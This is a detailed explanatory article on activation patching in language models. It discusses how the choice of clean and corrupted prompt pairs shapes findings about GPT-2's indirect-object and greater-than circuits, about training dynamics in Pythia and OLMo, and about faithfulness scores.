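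In the last three sentences no name appears twice, so there is no right answer. If Alice gives the milk, for example, the recipient could be either John or Mary. The two versions that replace only one mention of John are meant to test the effect of the repetition, though they also change the name at that position. Only the last sentence replaces every name, as in the ABC prompts Wang and colleagues used.

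Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes when searching for components, because a narrow change gives a better idea of what each component tracks. To check a finished circuit, they recommend a wide range of prompts that varies everything the circuit is supposed to depend on. Replacing all the names is the widest change in their list, but it still keeps some things constant. For example, the right answer doesn't appear twice in any of the nine sentences, including the clean one.

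### When the indirect object appears twice

The three-step procedure breaks down if Mary is mentioned twice as well, because the second step then removes both names and leaves nothing to output. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the milk. The model's logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and it preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases instead of 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the logit difference rose slightly to 3.64 and the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the problem. (A sentence about a third person would have been a more neutral comparison, since another mention of John gives the model one more reason to avoid his name.)

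The drop supports the claim that the model relies on repetition. But the model still preferred the right name more than three quarters of the time, and the procedure doesn't explain how. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as to S2. Because neither their IOI sentences nor their ABC sentences contain this pattern, they called it "beyond the analysis".

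Patching between these prompts could not distinguish a head that responds to any repeated name from one that responds only when exactly one name repeats. In every clean sentence the subject appeared twice and the indirect object (IO) once, while in every ABC sentence each name appeared once, so the two heads would have behaved alike on every prompt.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, took up the question with 200 prompts of each kind. They inserted "Mary was happy" into the sentence, and in a further version added "Mary sat on a bench". They measured both the full model and the 26-head circuit:

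| Mentions of Mary | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit did better than the model on the sentences where it should have failed. This happened because the researchers, like Wang and colleagues, replaced everything outside the circuit with averages. The original search had found that information about repetition needed to reach the S-inhibition heads only from S2, so the circuit contained no such route from the second "Mary". The averages therefore removed the information that Mary was repeated, leaving John as the only repeated name. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attended about equally to the two repeated names, but in the circuit it attended much more to John.

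When Nainani and colleagues repeated the search on the new prompts, they found the same 26 heads, plus ten connections from the second "Mary". Adding these connections lowered the circuit's logit difference on those prompts to 1.62, which was below the model's 2.12 but no longer misleadingly high. The original contrast had therefore found the right heads but missed some of the inputs they respond to. The researchers also found a clue to how the model chooses between two repeated names. The model did better when Mary was named first, and one previous token head attended mostly to whichever name came first.

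In a 2026 test, repeating the IO had a much smaller effect. The test used 128 matched pairs of sentences, such as "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to" and the same sentence with "Cedar Park" in place of "Mary Park". The extra "Mary" lowered the logit difference by only 0.23 on average, and the share of correct preferences fell from 95.4% to 94.5%. The standard deviation across pairs was 0.84, so the extra mention probably raised the logit difference in many pairs.

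The duplicate token heads did detect the repetition. They put a little over half of their attention from the "Mary" in "Mary Park" on the earlier "Mary", compared with almost none from "Cedar". But the S-inhibition heads mostly continued to attend to S2, so detecting a repeated name is evidently not enough to suppress it.

The most likely explanation for the difference is grammatical. In "Mary had a good day", Mary is the subject of her own clause, as John is when he gives the milk. In "Mary Park", "Mary" is just part of a place name. The S-inhibition heads may respond mainly to repeated names that are subjects. The original prompts could not have shown this because S2 was always both repeated and a subject. However, the comparison is imperfect because the tests used different templates and baselines, and even the two that made Mary a subject produced different drops, 2.32 and 1.37. A direct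 test would place the second "Mary" in each role within otherwise matched sentences.

### The same contrast at two stages of training

The comparisons so far varied the prompts and used a fully trained model. If we keep the prompts fixed and vary the model instead, the same contrast between clean and corrupted prompts can produce opposite effects.

Pythia is a family of open language models, each with 154 versions saved during training. Early in training, these models go through a phase of preferring the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. A 2026 workshop paper, *Detection Without Suppression*, patched the S2 position of Pythia-160M with activations from a sentence in which the name at that position was not a repeat. This raised the logit difference by 0.94 during the early phase but lowered it by 4.13 after the model had learned the task.

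Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, investigated why. They paired "Mary and John ... John gave a drink to" with a version in which Alice does the giving, and copied the S2 activations in layers 3 to 5 from the second sentence into the first. At the low point, after 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the patch moved the average logit difference from −0.75 to +0.20, which reversed the model's preference. At the end of training, it moved the difference from 3.79 to −0.33.

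The early model already had heads that copied the repeated name to the output, but little that suppressed it. The head that later suppressed the name most put less than 1% of its attention on S2 at the low point and 93% by the end of training. When Dahiya and Blondin transplanted this head's final parameters into the early model, the logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85. So the prompt pair determined which information the patch removed, but whether removing it helped or hurt depended on how the rest of the model used it. The effect of the same S2 patch also reversed in OLMo-1B, a model from another family, where the patch raised the logit difference by only 0.04 early in training and lowered it by 5.14 at the end.

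At the low point, Pythia-160M's top prediction was neither of the two names on 98.67% of the prompts, although the logit difference clearly favored the repeated name.

The patch replaced everything the model held at S2 in those layers, including the identity of the name, so it doesn't by itself establish that information about repetition was harmful early and useful later. When Dahiya and Blondin inserted a random vector of the same length instead, the effects were almost the same, at +0.92 and −4.13. The patch mainly measured the effect of destroying the contents of S2, so the choice of "Alice" hardly mattered.

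The random vectors also allowed a better test of whether S2 is special. *Detection Without Suppression* reports an effect of exactly 0.000 at a different position, but that result was inevitable if the position comes before S2. A random vector, by contrast, changes the activation at any position. Dahiya and Blondin found that inserting one at S1 raised the logit difference by about 2 at both stages, while inserting one at the IO lowered it by 3.5 early and by 9.1 at the end. Of the four positions they tried, only S2 had an effect that changed sign between stages.

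## How did separate changes to names and positions uncover two signals?

With ABC prompts, Wang and colleagues could show that the four S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, but not what information the heads pass on. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the heads might pass on the name itself, so that the name movers avoid "John" wherever it appears, or its position, so that they avoid the second name, whatever it is. Wang and colleagues call these the token signal and the position signal. Either signal would lead the model to predict "Mary", and an ABC prompt removes both at once because none of its names repeats.

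### Six versions of one sentence

To separate the signals, the researchers needed corrupted prompts that still had a repeated name. They made them with three changes to the original sentence:

- **Random names in the same places:** "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to". The repeated name is new, but it still comes second.
- **IO and S1 swapped:** "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". John is still the repeated name, but now he comes first.
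- **IO in place of S2:** "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The repeated name is now Mary, who comes first, so both the name and the place have changed.

None of these changes reverses only the name. Combining the last two does, because "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" makes Mary the repeated name and keeps it in second position. The three options for the name (original, random or inverted) and two for the position give six datasets, including the original.

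The researchers then replaced the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads in the clean run with the outputs those heads produced on each dataset, and let the later layers recompute. In the table, the logit difference is always the score of the clean sentence's correct answer ("Mary") minus the score of its subject ("John").

| Sentence supplying the patch | Token signal | Position signal | Logit difference |
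|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John ... John gave | Original | Original | 3.55 |
| Alice and Bob ... Bob gave | Random | Original | 2.45 |
| John and Mary ... Mary gave | Inverted | Original | 1.77 |
| John and Mary ... John gave | Original | Inverted | −0.99 |
| Bob and Alice ... Bob gave | Random | Inverted | −1.96 |
| Mary and John ... Mary gave | Inverted | Inverted | −3.16 |

The fourth row is the most surprising because the patch makes the model prefer "John", even though "Mary" is the right answer to both the clean sentence and the one supplying the patch. In the sentence supplying the patch, the name to avoid comes first, so the position signal steers the name movers away from the first name. In the clean sentence, that name is Mary. The token signal still steers them away from John, but it is too weak to prevent the reversal.

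The four heads look more or less important depending on the contrast. Patching from the sentence with random names lowers the logit difference by 1.10, less than a third of the baseline, so a researcher who tried only that pair would think the heads contributed modestly. Swapping IO and S1 lowers it by 4.54, and replacing S2 with the IO lowers it by 6.71.

### Do the two signals add up?

Wang and colleagues summarised the six results in a formula. Let *P* be 1 if the position signal is original and −1 if it is inverted. Let *T* be 1 if the token signal is original, 0 if it is random and −1 if it is inverted. Then

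logit difference ≈ 2.31*P* + 0.99*T*

| *P* | *T* | Measured | Formula | Formula plus 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.55 | 3.30 | 3.58 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.45 | 2.31 | 2.59 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.77 | 1.32 | 1.60 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.99 | −1.32 | −1.04 |
| −1 | 0 | −1.96 | −2.31 | −2.03 |
| −1 | −1 | −3.16 | −3.30 | −3.02 |

The formula is off by 0.28 on average, or about 8% of the baseline (Wang and colleagues give 7%). All six measured values are higher than the formula's, so it is missing a constant. Adding 0.28 cuts the average error to 0.10 and doesn't change the best values of the other two coefficients.

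The constant probably comes from parts of the model outside these four heads. If everything relevant to the choice of name passed through them, patching them from the sentence where Mary gives the drink should change 3.55 to about −3.55. The measured value is −3.16, so something else still slightly favours Mary.

Because 2.31 is larger than 0.99, the position signal determines which name scores higher in all six cases. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, draw the same conclusion from the linear model that the *MIB* benchmark uses for this task.

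The effects of changing the name and the position nearly add, which rules out a strong dependence between the two signals. Inverting the position lowers the logit difference by 4.54 when the name is original, 4.41 when it is random and 4.93 when it is inverted. If the signals fed an AND gate, the position would matter only when the name was right, and if they fed an OR gate, only when the name was wrong.

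A single head could carry both signals, so the model doesn't necessarily store them separately. The results are also averages over many sentences, and they would still add up if the name movers followed only the position in some sentences and only the name in others.

### Tracing the position signal upstream

The S-inhibition heads read mainly from S2, so the position of S1 must already be stored there. The duplicate token and induction heads were the obvious source, because where they attend depends on S1's position.

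Wang and colleagues patched these earlier heads with outputs from sentences with a different position signal. The resulting drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they instead used sentences with different names in the same positions, the effect was less than 8% of that drop. The earlier heads therefore supply most of the position signal and very little of the token signal. The S-inhibition heads can presumably get the name from S2 itself, since the word there is the name to avoid.

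*InversionView* (2024) supports this with a different method, which generates other inputs that produce nearly the same activation and looks for what they have in common. For induction head 5.5, the inputs shared the position of the name's earlier mention but not the name. Head 5.9, another of the circuit's induction heads, seemed to hold almost no information. It may detect whether a sentence has the IOI pattern at all, which the method could not have revealed because nearly all the generated inputs had that pattern.

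*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) analyzed the heads using feature dictionaries, which express an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. The name movers' queries appeared to contain only position features. Their keys, the vectors that queries are matched against, also contained position features, while their values, which determine what a head copies, mostly contained names. This suggests that the position signal works through the query, which selects a place in the sentence, and the head then copies whichever name is there.

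But the dictionary probably missed the token signal. It showed only position features in the query, yet Wang and colleagues found that changing only the names still shifted the name movers' attention somewhat.

### What does "position" mean here?

Swapping Mary and John changes several things at once. John moves from second place to first, the distance between his two mentions grows, and he is now on the other side of the word "and". The six datasets can't show which of these the model uses.

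Wang and colleagues also patched the S-inhibition heads with outputs from sentences that had a longer opening but the same distance between S1 and S2. The logit difference went from 3.56 to 3.57, so the heads don't appear to rely on how far into the text a name is. The researchers expected the signal to be mostly about the distance between S1 and S2, but this test could not confirm that because it held the distance fixed. They described the exact nature of the signals as an open question.

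Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) proposed an answer in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a dictionary of features from a model's activations. In layer 5, which contains induction heads, they found three features whose removal noticeably lowered the logit difference. All three responded to repeated words, and which ones mattered depended on whether the earlier mention came before or after "and".

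They then tested the idea by noising, without the autoencoder. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2 with outputs from altered sentences, and scaled the results so that 100% is the normal logit difference and 0% is the result of setting those outputs to zero.

In one test they changed the names and added text at the start and between S1 and S2, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of its logit difference, even though the distance between S1 and S2 had changed. In the other test they only replaced "and" with "alongside", as in "When Mary alongside John went to the store", and the model retained just 43%.

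The result doesn't depend on an odd choice of word. The model retained 68% for "plus", 47% for "with", 35% for a comma and 29% for "including". "Plus" may have the highest figure because it is closest in meaning to "and".

Kissane and colleagues go a little beyond this evidence when they conclude that the position signal is only which side of "and" a name is on. If these layers contributed nothing else, replacing "and" should have brought the score close to zero. The remaining score could come from a weaker cue to position, or from the information that some name repeats, which is the same in both sentences.

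The induction heads attend to the word after S1, which fits the importance of "and". If John was named first, that word is "and"; if he was named second, it is a word like "went". The heads can therefore distinguish the two orders without measuring distance. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes features of this kind. When John is named first and then repeated, one group of features detects the "and" after his name, and later features use it to retrieve the name that follows "and".

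In such a sentence, the position signal increases attention to the right name as well as reducing attention to the wrong one. Kissane and colleagues found this when they traced one route from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to name mover 9.9. The signal reduced attention to the name after "and" when that name was John's and increased it when the name was Mary's. Eight pairs of features accounted for 62% of the variation in these attention scores across 100 prompts. The name "S-inhibition" therefore describes only part of what these heads do.

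### Setting the signal by hand

The experiments so far took their replacement activations from other sentences. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) instead split each S-inhibition head's weights into 64 parts, each of which can write along only one direction in the residual stream. In most of these heads, one or two parts were a much closer match than the rest to what name mover 9.9 reads.

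They replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a multiple of one such direction, so the head could no longer pass on any information from the sentence. Changing the multiple moved the name mover's attention between the first and second names, regardless of which name was the right answer. This is strong evidence that a position signal can work without any information about the names.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) takes position to be the main part of the S-inhibition signal. It also describes how patching a chosen direction can change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, which makes the direction look more meaningful than it is. To address this concern, Merullo and colleagues patched their directions between pairs of similar IOI sentences. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference and switched the answer in 35% of cases. These directions,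 found from the weights alone, did nearly as well as a direction optimised for the task, which achieved 111.5% and 45.1%.

Merullo and colleagues also tried longer lists, with prompts that named several objects and then repeated all but one, which the model had to supply. By varying three of the S-inhibition directions together, they could steer the name mover to particular places in the list, although this stopped working at around nine or ten objects. With three objects, choosing the setting to match the correct answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86%.

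These results are hard to explain with a signal that only records the side of "and", since that signal could not pick out one object among eight. But Kissane and colleagues tested only two names joined by "and", where the side of "and" is enough to identify the place. Both findings could hold if the earlier heads supply only the side of "and" in IOI sentences, but the name movers can respond to a wider range of positions.

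### Beyond GPT-2 small

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) uses the test for token and position signals to identify S-inhibition heads in other models. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) compares the two signals more directly in six models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5 32B. The prompt pairs differ only in who gives the drink, so the name and position change together, as in the last row of Wang and colleagues' results.

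To separate the two signals, Schiffman first measured how the activation at S2 changed within each pair. Schiffman then subtracted the difference between the two names, each read on its own, and averaged the results over many pairs. This left one direction shared by all names. It can't identify a particular name, so it can mark only whether the first or the second name repeats.

Adding both this direction and the difference between the names reversed the answer in all six models, but neither did so reliably alone. A score of 1 means the model ranks the names correctly, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal. Depending on the model, adding the shared direction alone gave scores between 0.45 and 1, and adding the name difference alone gave scores between 0.31 and 0.98. Adding both gave scores below 0.03.

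In GPT-2 small, by contrast, Wang and colleagues reversed the average preference by changing the position signal alone. They replaced the outputs of the S-inhibition heads with outputs from a real sentence, whereas Schiffman added an average direction at S2, before those heads had read it. The results may differ because an average leaves out part of the position signal, or because larger models give the name more weight. Researchers could test the second explanation by repeating the six-dataset experiment on larger models.

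## What does the "01" year make the greater-than circuit about?

Names can only match or differ, but numbers can also be compared by size. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied how GPT-2 small makes this comparison in sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model has to supply the last two digits of the end year, and any number above 32 makes sense. They write the start year as XXYY, so here XX is 17 and YY is 32.

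All their sentences follow this template, with 120 nouns for things that can last, centuries from 11 to 17, and YY from 02 to 98. The limits on YY come from GPT-2's tokenizer, which splits 1732 into "17" and "32" but treats 1700 as a single token, so in ordinary text the model never receives "17" followed by "00".

Since there are many right answers, the researchers add up probabilities. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability the model gives to the two-digit year *y*. Then

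probability difference = (sum of *p*(*y*) for *y* > YY) − (sum of *p*(*y*) for *y* ≤ YY)

This score ranges from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% on 10,000 sentences. A model that always answered 99 would score 1, so the researchers also measured how sharply the probabilities change at YY, by subtracting *p*(YY − 1) from *p*(YY + 1). GPT-2 small averaged 6.0% on this second measure, so its answers depend on the start year.

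The corrupted prompts replace YY with 01, as in "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17", and are otherwise identical to the clean prompts. YY is the eighth of the sentence's 12 tokens, so patching can have an effect only at that position or later.

Researchers still use this pair. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) pairs start years of the form 13xy with 1301, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the 01 version as removing the lower bound on the answer. The 01 year does still set a lower bound, but it rules out almost no answers.

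### Why 01 and not a random year?

Hanna and colleagues chose 01 because it causes a larger error. A component that normally makes years after YY more likely will, when patched, make years after 01 more likely, and many of those are wrong for the clean sentence.

A simple calculation (not one of their results) illustrates how much the choice matters. Suppose a single component determines the answer by taking a reference year from the prompt and spreading the probability evenly over all later years up to 99. On a clean sentence the reference year is YY, so the score is 1. Patching replaces YY with the year from the corrupted prompt.

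| YY | Patched from | Years favoured | Right | Wrong | Probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | No patch | 33 to 99 | 67 | 0 | 1 |
| 32 | 01 | 02 to 99 | 67 | 31 | (67 − 31)/98 = 0.37 |
| 32 | 10 | 11 to 99 | 67 | 22 | (67 − 22)/89 = 0.51 |
| 32 | 60 | 61 to 99 | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| 80 | 01 | 02 to 99 | 19 | 79 | (19 − 79)/98 = −0.61 |

When the patch comes from 60, the component stops favouring the years 33 to 60, but all the years it still favours are right, so the score doesn't change. A researcher who happened to draw 60 would conclude that the component is irrelevant, even though it alone determines the answer.

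For a reference year *r* below YY, the score after patching is

(99 + *r* − 2·YY) / (99 − *r*)

and for any *r* from YY upwards it is 1. Averaged over start years from 02 to 98, patching from 01 lowers the score by 1. A reference year drawn at random from the same range lowers it by only 0.49 on average, and just over half of the draws don't lower it at all. Even 01 has little effect when the start year is early. For YY = 05, it lowers the score by only 0.08, so the researcher has to average over many start years.

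GPT-2 differs from this component in two ways. First, it doesn't favour all later years equally. Its probabilities drop about 15 to 20 years after YY, probably because wars and pilgrimages in its training data rarely lasted longer. If the component favoured only the next 20 years, patching from either 01 or 10 would reduce the score for YY = 32 to −1, so 01 would have no advantage over 10. Patching from 60 would still not change the score.

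Second, the model treats 01 differently from other numbers. Hanna and colleagues found that the heads that read YY pay it rather little attention when it is 01. The two prompts therefore differ both in the number and in how much these heads attend to it. When they used the 01 version only for the inputs that determine where these heads attend, the circuit's performance fell by 15%.

### The circuit

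The researchers used path patching to search backwards from the output. They first sent 01 activations along each component's direct path to the logits, and MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest effects. An MLP layer works on one position at a time, and YY is four positions before the end, so attention heads must carry information about YY to the final position. Patching the paths into the MLPs showed that MLP 9 relies on head 9.1, and MLP 8 relies on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

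These seven heads attend from the last position to YY. To find out what they pass on, the researchers multiplied each head's output by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into logits. The highest-scoring token in the vocabulary was YY. Since YY is a wrong answer, the heads evidently pass on the number to compare with, not the result of a comparison.

The same calculation for MLPs 9 and 10 showed them raising the scores of exactly the years above YY. MLP 11 favoured roughly the first 50 years after YY. MLP 8 showed no such pattern, so the researchers tested whether it acts mainly through the later MLPs. They sent 01 activations along only the direct path from an MLP to the logits, or only the indirect paths through other MLPs, and measured how far performance fell:

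| Layer | Direct path patched | Indirect paths patched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 8 therefore affects the answer mostly through later layers, while MLP 10 mostly acts on it directly. MLP 11 is in the last layer, so it can only affect the answer directly.

No single neuron in MLP 10 performs the comparison, because the right pattern of scores has to shift with YY. Each neuron raises the scores of some years and lowers others in a fixed pattern, and its activation changes only the strength of that pattern. The summed contributions of the ten most important of the 3,072 neurons gave a rough version of greater-than.

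*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) found a similar arrangement in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B. Some neurons compared two numbers only within limited ranges, and neurons in the next layer combined those results into a comparison that worked over the whole range.

To test the GPT-2 circuit, Hanna and colleagues ran the model with clean inputs on some paths and 01 inputs on the rest:

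| Clean input | 01 input | Probability difference |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | Nothing | 81.7% |
| Circuit | Everything else | 72.7% |
| Everything else | Circuit | −36.6% |

The circuit alone keeps about 89% of the model's score. A longer version that extends back to the input scored 71.5%. It adds the parts that process YY at its own position, mainly MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0.

A score of −36.6% is what we might expect from a model that still predicts later years, but for a war that began in 1701. If the model treated every sentence as starting in 01 and spread its answers evenly over the years from 02 to 99, it would average 0. If it favoured only the 20 years after 01, it would average −80%. The negative score therefore doesn't mean that the model has switched to predicting earlier years.

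The list of heads is less settled than these results suggest. A poster by Hanna and colleagues and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) both include head 6.1, for a total of eight. Hanna and colleagues' paper leaves 6.1 out and mentions it only as an extra head that GPT-2 needs for a different kind of prompt.

The choice of corruption also affects which heads a search finds. Zhang and Nanda compared 01 with random noise added to the token vector of YY, which damages the number without supplying another. They denoised each head on 300 prompts and describe the two sets of heads they found as mostly disjoint, but their lists overlap more than this suggests. With probability as the metric, they found three heads using 01, all in the paper's circuit. They found seven using noise, including two of those three, and five of the seven are in the circuit. Noise did worse with the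 logit difference, where only two of the five helpful heads they found are in the circuit.

### What stays the same in both prompts

The 01 pair shows how the model gets from YY to a set of later years. Both prompts have the same century, noun and wording, so the circuit doesn't explain how the model uses any of these. Each would need its own pair of prompts. Hanna and colleagues didn't test any of the pairs proposed below.

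| Held fixed by the 01 pair | Clean prompt | Proposed corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The century | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year | The war lasted from the year 1532 to the year |
| The expectation of a year | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | The war began in the year 1732 and it killed 17 |
| The typical duration | The dynasty lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | The trip lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 |
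| Greater-than over less-than | 1703, 1709, 1716, 1721, 1732, 17 | 1791, 1776, 1758, 1743, 1732, 17 |

The original sentences end in "17", so the model never has to choose a century. When Hanna and colleagues removed that token, GPT-2 put about 89% of its probability on valid continuations, so there is a behaviour to explain. The proposed pair uses an earlier century for the same reason that the original pair uses 01. The metric would be the probability of end years from 1700 onwards minus the probability of earlier ones.

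After "it killed 17", the text could continue with "people" or a comma, so a two-digit year is no longer the obvious next token. Unlike the logit difference in the IOI task, the probability difference can reveal the components that make a year likely, because it halves if a patch halves the probability of every year. But the total probability of all two-digit numbers would be a better metric for this, because it doesn't depend on whether the years are early or late.

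**The typical duration.** A dynasty should last longer than a trip, but the valid end years are the same for both, so the probability difference might hardly change. A better metric would compare the probability of the first few years after 32 with that of later ones. The researcher would first have to check that GPT-2 gives different answers for the two nouns, since Hanna and colleagues only suggest that it has learned typical durations. MLP 11 favours roughly the 50 years after YY. The 01 pair shows that changing YY moves the start of that period, but it can't show what sets the length.

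### Why greater-than and not less-than?

The table's last row matters most for what we can call this circuit. The right answer is a later year in every clean and corrupted sentence, so patching between them shows how the model computes greater-than, but not what causes it to do so.

Hanna and colleagues found that GPT-2 often uses the greater-than circuit when it shouldn't. Given sentences like "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where the answer has to be below 32, the model predicted numbers above 32. It made the same mistake with "The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7", although years BC count down. The model used the circuit in both cases, and disrupting parts of it improved the answers.

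These mistakes count against the idea that GPT-2 understands that a war ends after it starts, which the results for the original sentences alone might suggest. The circuit is better described as taking a number from earlier in the text and favouring larger ones. Some other part of the model must determine when this happens, and patching with the 01 pair can't locate it because both prompts contain the same cues.

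GPT-2 may even favour larger numbers by default. The researchers also tried lists of random years from one century, where any number could come next. After short lists, GPT-2 mostly predicted numbers larger than the last one. The share of smaller numbers rose with the length of the list and reached half at 20 numbers. The greater-than circuit was responsible here as well.

Swapping "started" and "ended" in "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" reverses the right answer, but GPT-2 still predicts later years, using the same circuit. Patching between the two sentences would therefore have almost no effect to measure, though they are the obvious pair for this question. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding circuits, gives a similar warning about attribution patching when both prompts have the same answer.

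That is why the proposed pair uses lists. After a rising list, GPT-2 predicts larger numbers. After the falling list "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16", it gave roughly equal weight to numbers above and below YY, and it relied on a different set of heads and MLPs. A rising and a falling list that both end in "1732, 17" should therefore produce different outputs even though YY and the final century are the same. But the earlier numbers have to differ, so patching would also pick up heads that track those numbers rather than the direction. The results might also apply only to lists.

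A model that can do both comparisons would allow a better test. Hindupur and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B to complete sentences like "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". In the corrupted version, they replaced 60 with 3. When they successfully patched activations from the first sentence into the second, the model answered 3, not 60. The patch had transferred the information that the first number was larger, but not the number itself.

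The task in all their prompts is to find the maximum, so this contrast doesn't vary the direction of the comparison either. One could vary it by replacing "maximum" with "minimum", keeping 60 and 10, and changing the prompt's solved example to match. If Qwen got both versions right, patching between them should show how the model detects which comparison is required.

### Does the circuit work for other sentences?

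Hanna and colleagues tested their circuit on three other kinds of prompt that call for a larger number. They left only the original circuit intact and measured how much of the model's performance remained:

| Prompt | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17 | 98.8% |
| The price of that watch ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17 | 88.9% |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17 | 67.8% |

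The first prompt is still about years and means nearly the same as the original. The second is about prices, so the circuit evidently isn't limited to dates. For the list, GPT-2 also used MLP 7 and two more heads, and adding them to the circuit raised the figure to 90.3%.

These figures extend the claim about YY to new sentences, but they don't test the choice between greater-than and less-than, because a larger number fits all three prompts. The circuit also recovered more than 90% of the model's performance on the two kinds of sentence that GPT-2 gets wrong, so a high figure means that the circuit reproduces the model's behavior, whether or not that behavior is correct.

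The figures also don't establish whether GPT-2 compares numbers in general. The MLPs could have memorised which years come after each YY, and such a lookup table would work in prompts about prices as well as wars. The researchers found that the model's internal representations arrange the years in order, but removing the directions that encode this order made little difference to its performance. They place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and generalisation.

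The transfer tests also ran mostly in one direction, from the original sentences to new ones. A circuit found on the price sentences might do worse on the original ones. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested both directions for 136 pairs of task variants, though not for greater-than. Circuits worked in both directions for 43 pairs and in only one for 86. So GPT-2 may handle prices with the same mechanism as years, or with one that only partly overlaps.

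The 01 pair can also fail to carry over to a model that splits years into different tokens. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports 100% accuracy on this task for GPT-2 small and 0.0% for Llama-3-8B, a much larger model. Llama splits a year into three digits and then one, so "17" is not a natural start for an end year, and YY is not a token. Changing 1732 to 1701 would turn "173" and "2" into "170" and "1", which alters two tokens and splits the number being compared between them.

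Even among models that do the task well, the heads that read the start year matter more in some than in others. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tested three models with about a billion active parameters each, all of which gave a valid end year as their top answer 99.6% of the time. In each model, Xu chose the five heads that attended most selectively from the last position to YY and replaced their outputs with averages over the test sentences. The share of valid answers fell by 69 percentage points in Pythia 1B, 4.6 in OLMoE 1B-7B, and only 0.6 in OLMo 1B, although in OLMo 1B the gap between the average logits of valid and invalid years also narrowed by 1.98, from about 5.

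Xu's sentences varied in noun, century and YY, so averaging removed information about all three, while the 01 pair would have removed only YY. The large drop in Pythia could therefore come partly from losing the century or the noun. Patching the same five heads from 01 prompts would show how much comes from YY alone.

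## How does the corrupted prompt enter a circuit's score?

To test a circuit, researchers usually run the model on the clean prompt but replace everything outside the circuit with its activation on the corrupted prompt. They then put the result on a scale:

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(corrupted)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(corrupted))

Here *m*(circuit) is the metric in the run just described, *m*(full model) is its value in an ordinary clean run, and *m*(corrupted) is its value when every component has its corrupted activation. A circuit scores 1 if its metric matches the full model's and 0 if it matches the fully corrupted model's. It can score above 1, for example if it leaves out heads that work against the right answer.

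The corrupted prompt enters this formula twice. It supplies the filler for everything outside the circuit, and it sets the zero of the scale.

### One circuit, three scores

In the toy model, where *m* = 2*p* + *t*, head A carries *p* and head B carries *t*. Both are +1 on the clean prompt, so the full model scores 3. Suppose a researcher proposes a circuit made of head A alone:

| The corrupted prompt flips | *m*(corrupted) | *m*(circuit) | Faithfulness |
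|---|---|---|---|
| *p* only | −1 | 3 | (3 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 1 |
| *t* only | 1 | 1 | (1 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 0 |
| both | −3 | 1 | (1 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 0.67 |

Each score is correct for its pair. When only *p* changes, B has the same value on both prompts, so leaving it out does not lower the score. When only *t* changes, A accounts for none of the difference between the two runs. When both change, A accounts for four of the six points of difference.

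The circuit has the same logit difference, 1, whether we flip only *t* or flip both, because the filler for B is the same. The score rises from 0 to 0.67 only because the zero of the scale moves from 1 to −3. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) counts a circuit as faithful if it scores at least 85%, a threshold taken from Hanna and colleagues. Head A meets this threshold for one of the three pairs.

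### What is the 87% for IOI relative to?

The best-known faithfulness figure uses a simpler scale. When Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside their 26-head circuit with averages over ABC prompts, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, which is 87% of its original value. They didn't subtract a corrupted score, so the ABC prompts affect this figure only through those averages.

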